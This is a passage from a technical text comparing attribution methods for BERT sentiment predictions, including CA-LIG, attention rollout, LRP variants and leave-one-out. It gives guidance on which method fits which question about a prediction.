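A different kind of test compares a method's top tokens with the words that human annotators marked as reasons for the label. Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, ran this test on film reviews. They introduce CA-LIG, which applies Integrated Gradients at every layer, combines the results with attention gradients and multiplies them across layers as rollout does. CA-LIG matched the annotators' words better than rollout, LRP and Integrated Gradients did.

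This is evidence of plausibility. Mersha and Kalita describe CA-LIG as more faithful, but they report removal tests only for images. In those tests, restoring the most relevant parts of an image gave an area under the curve of 0.617 for CA-LIG and 0.448 for LRP with the epsilon rule. These results from a vision model provide little evidence about which words BERT uses.

### Choosing a method

The best choice depends on what the researcher wants to know about the prediction.

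| Question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| How would the logit change if this word were missing? | Leave-one-out with the attention mask |
| How would it change if another word stood here? | Blank-out with a stated placeholder, or replacement with likely alternatives |
| How much does each word contribute to the current logit, for or against the class? | CP-LRP or AttnLRP |
| Which words together produce the prediction? | Removal of groups of words, with LRP to suggest candidates |
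| Which input tokens does attention lead back to from [CLS]? | Attention rollout, or ALTI to include the value vectors |

Leave-one-out gives the exact effect of removing a word from a short review in 21 forward passes, so there is little reason to approximate it. LRP is more useful for long texts and large collections, where its lead in removal tests was also clearest. The published results don't consistently favour CP-LRP or AttnLRP, so it makes sense to run both and examine the words they score differently. Rollout can't show whether a word supported the predicted class, and none of the removal tests on BERT-base justifies using it for that purpose.

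Combining LRP with removal can require much less computation than scoring every token by leave-one-out. For a 299-token passage, a researcher could use LRP to select ten candidates, mask each of them alone and then mask all ten together. This takes one backward pass and 12 forward passes, compared with 300 forward passes for leave-one-out. Masking the ten tokens together would also reveal redundancy among them, but it would not identify important tokens that LRP had missed.
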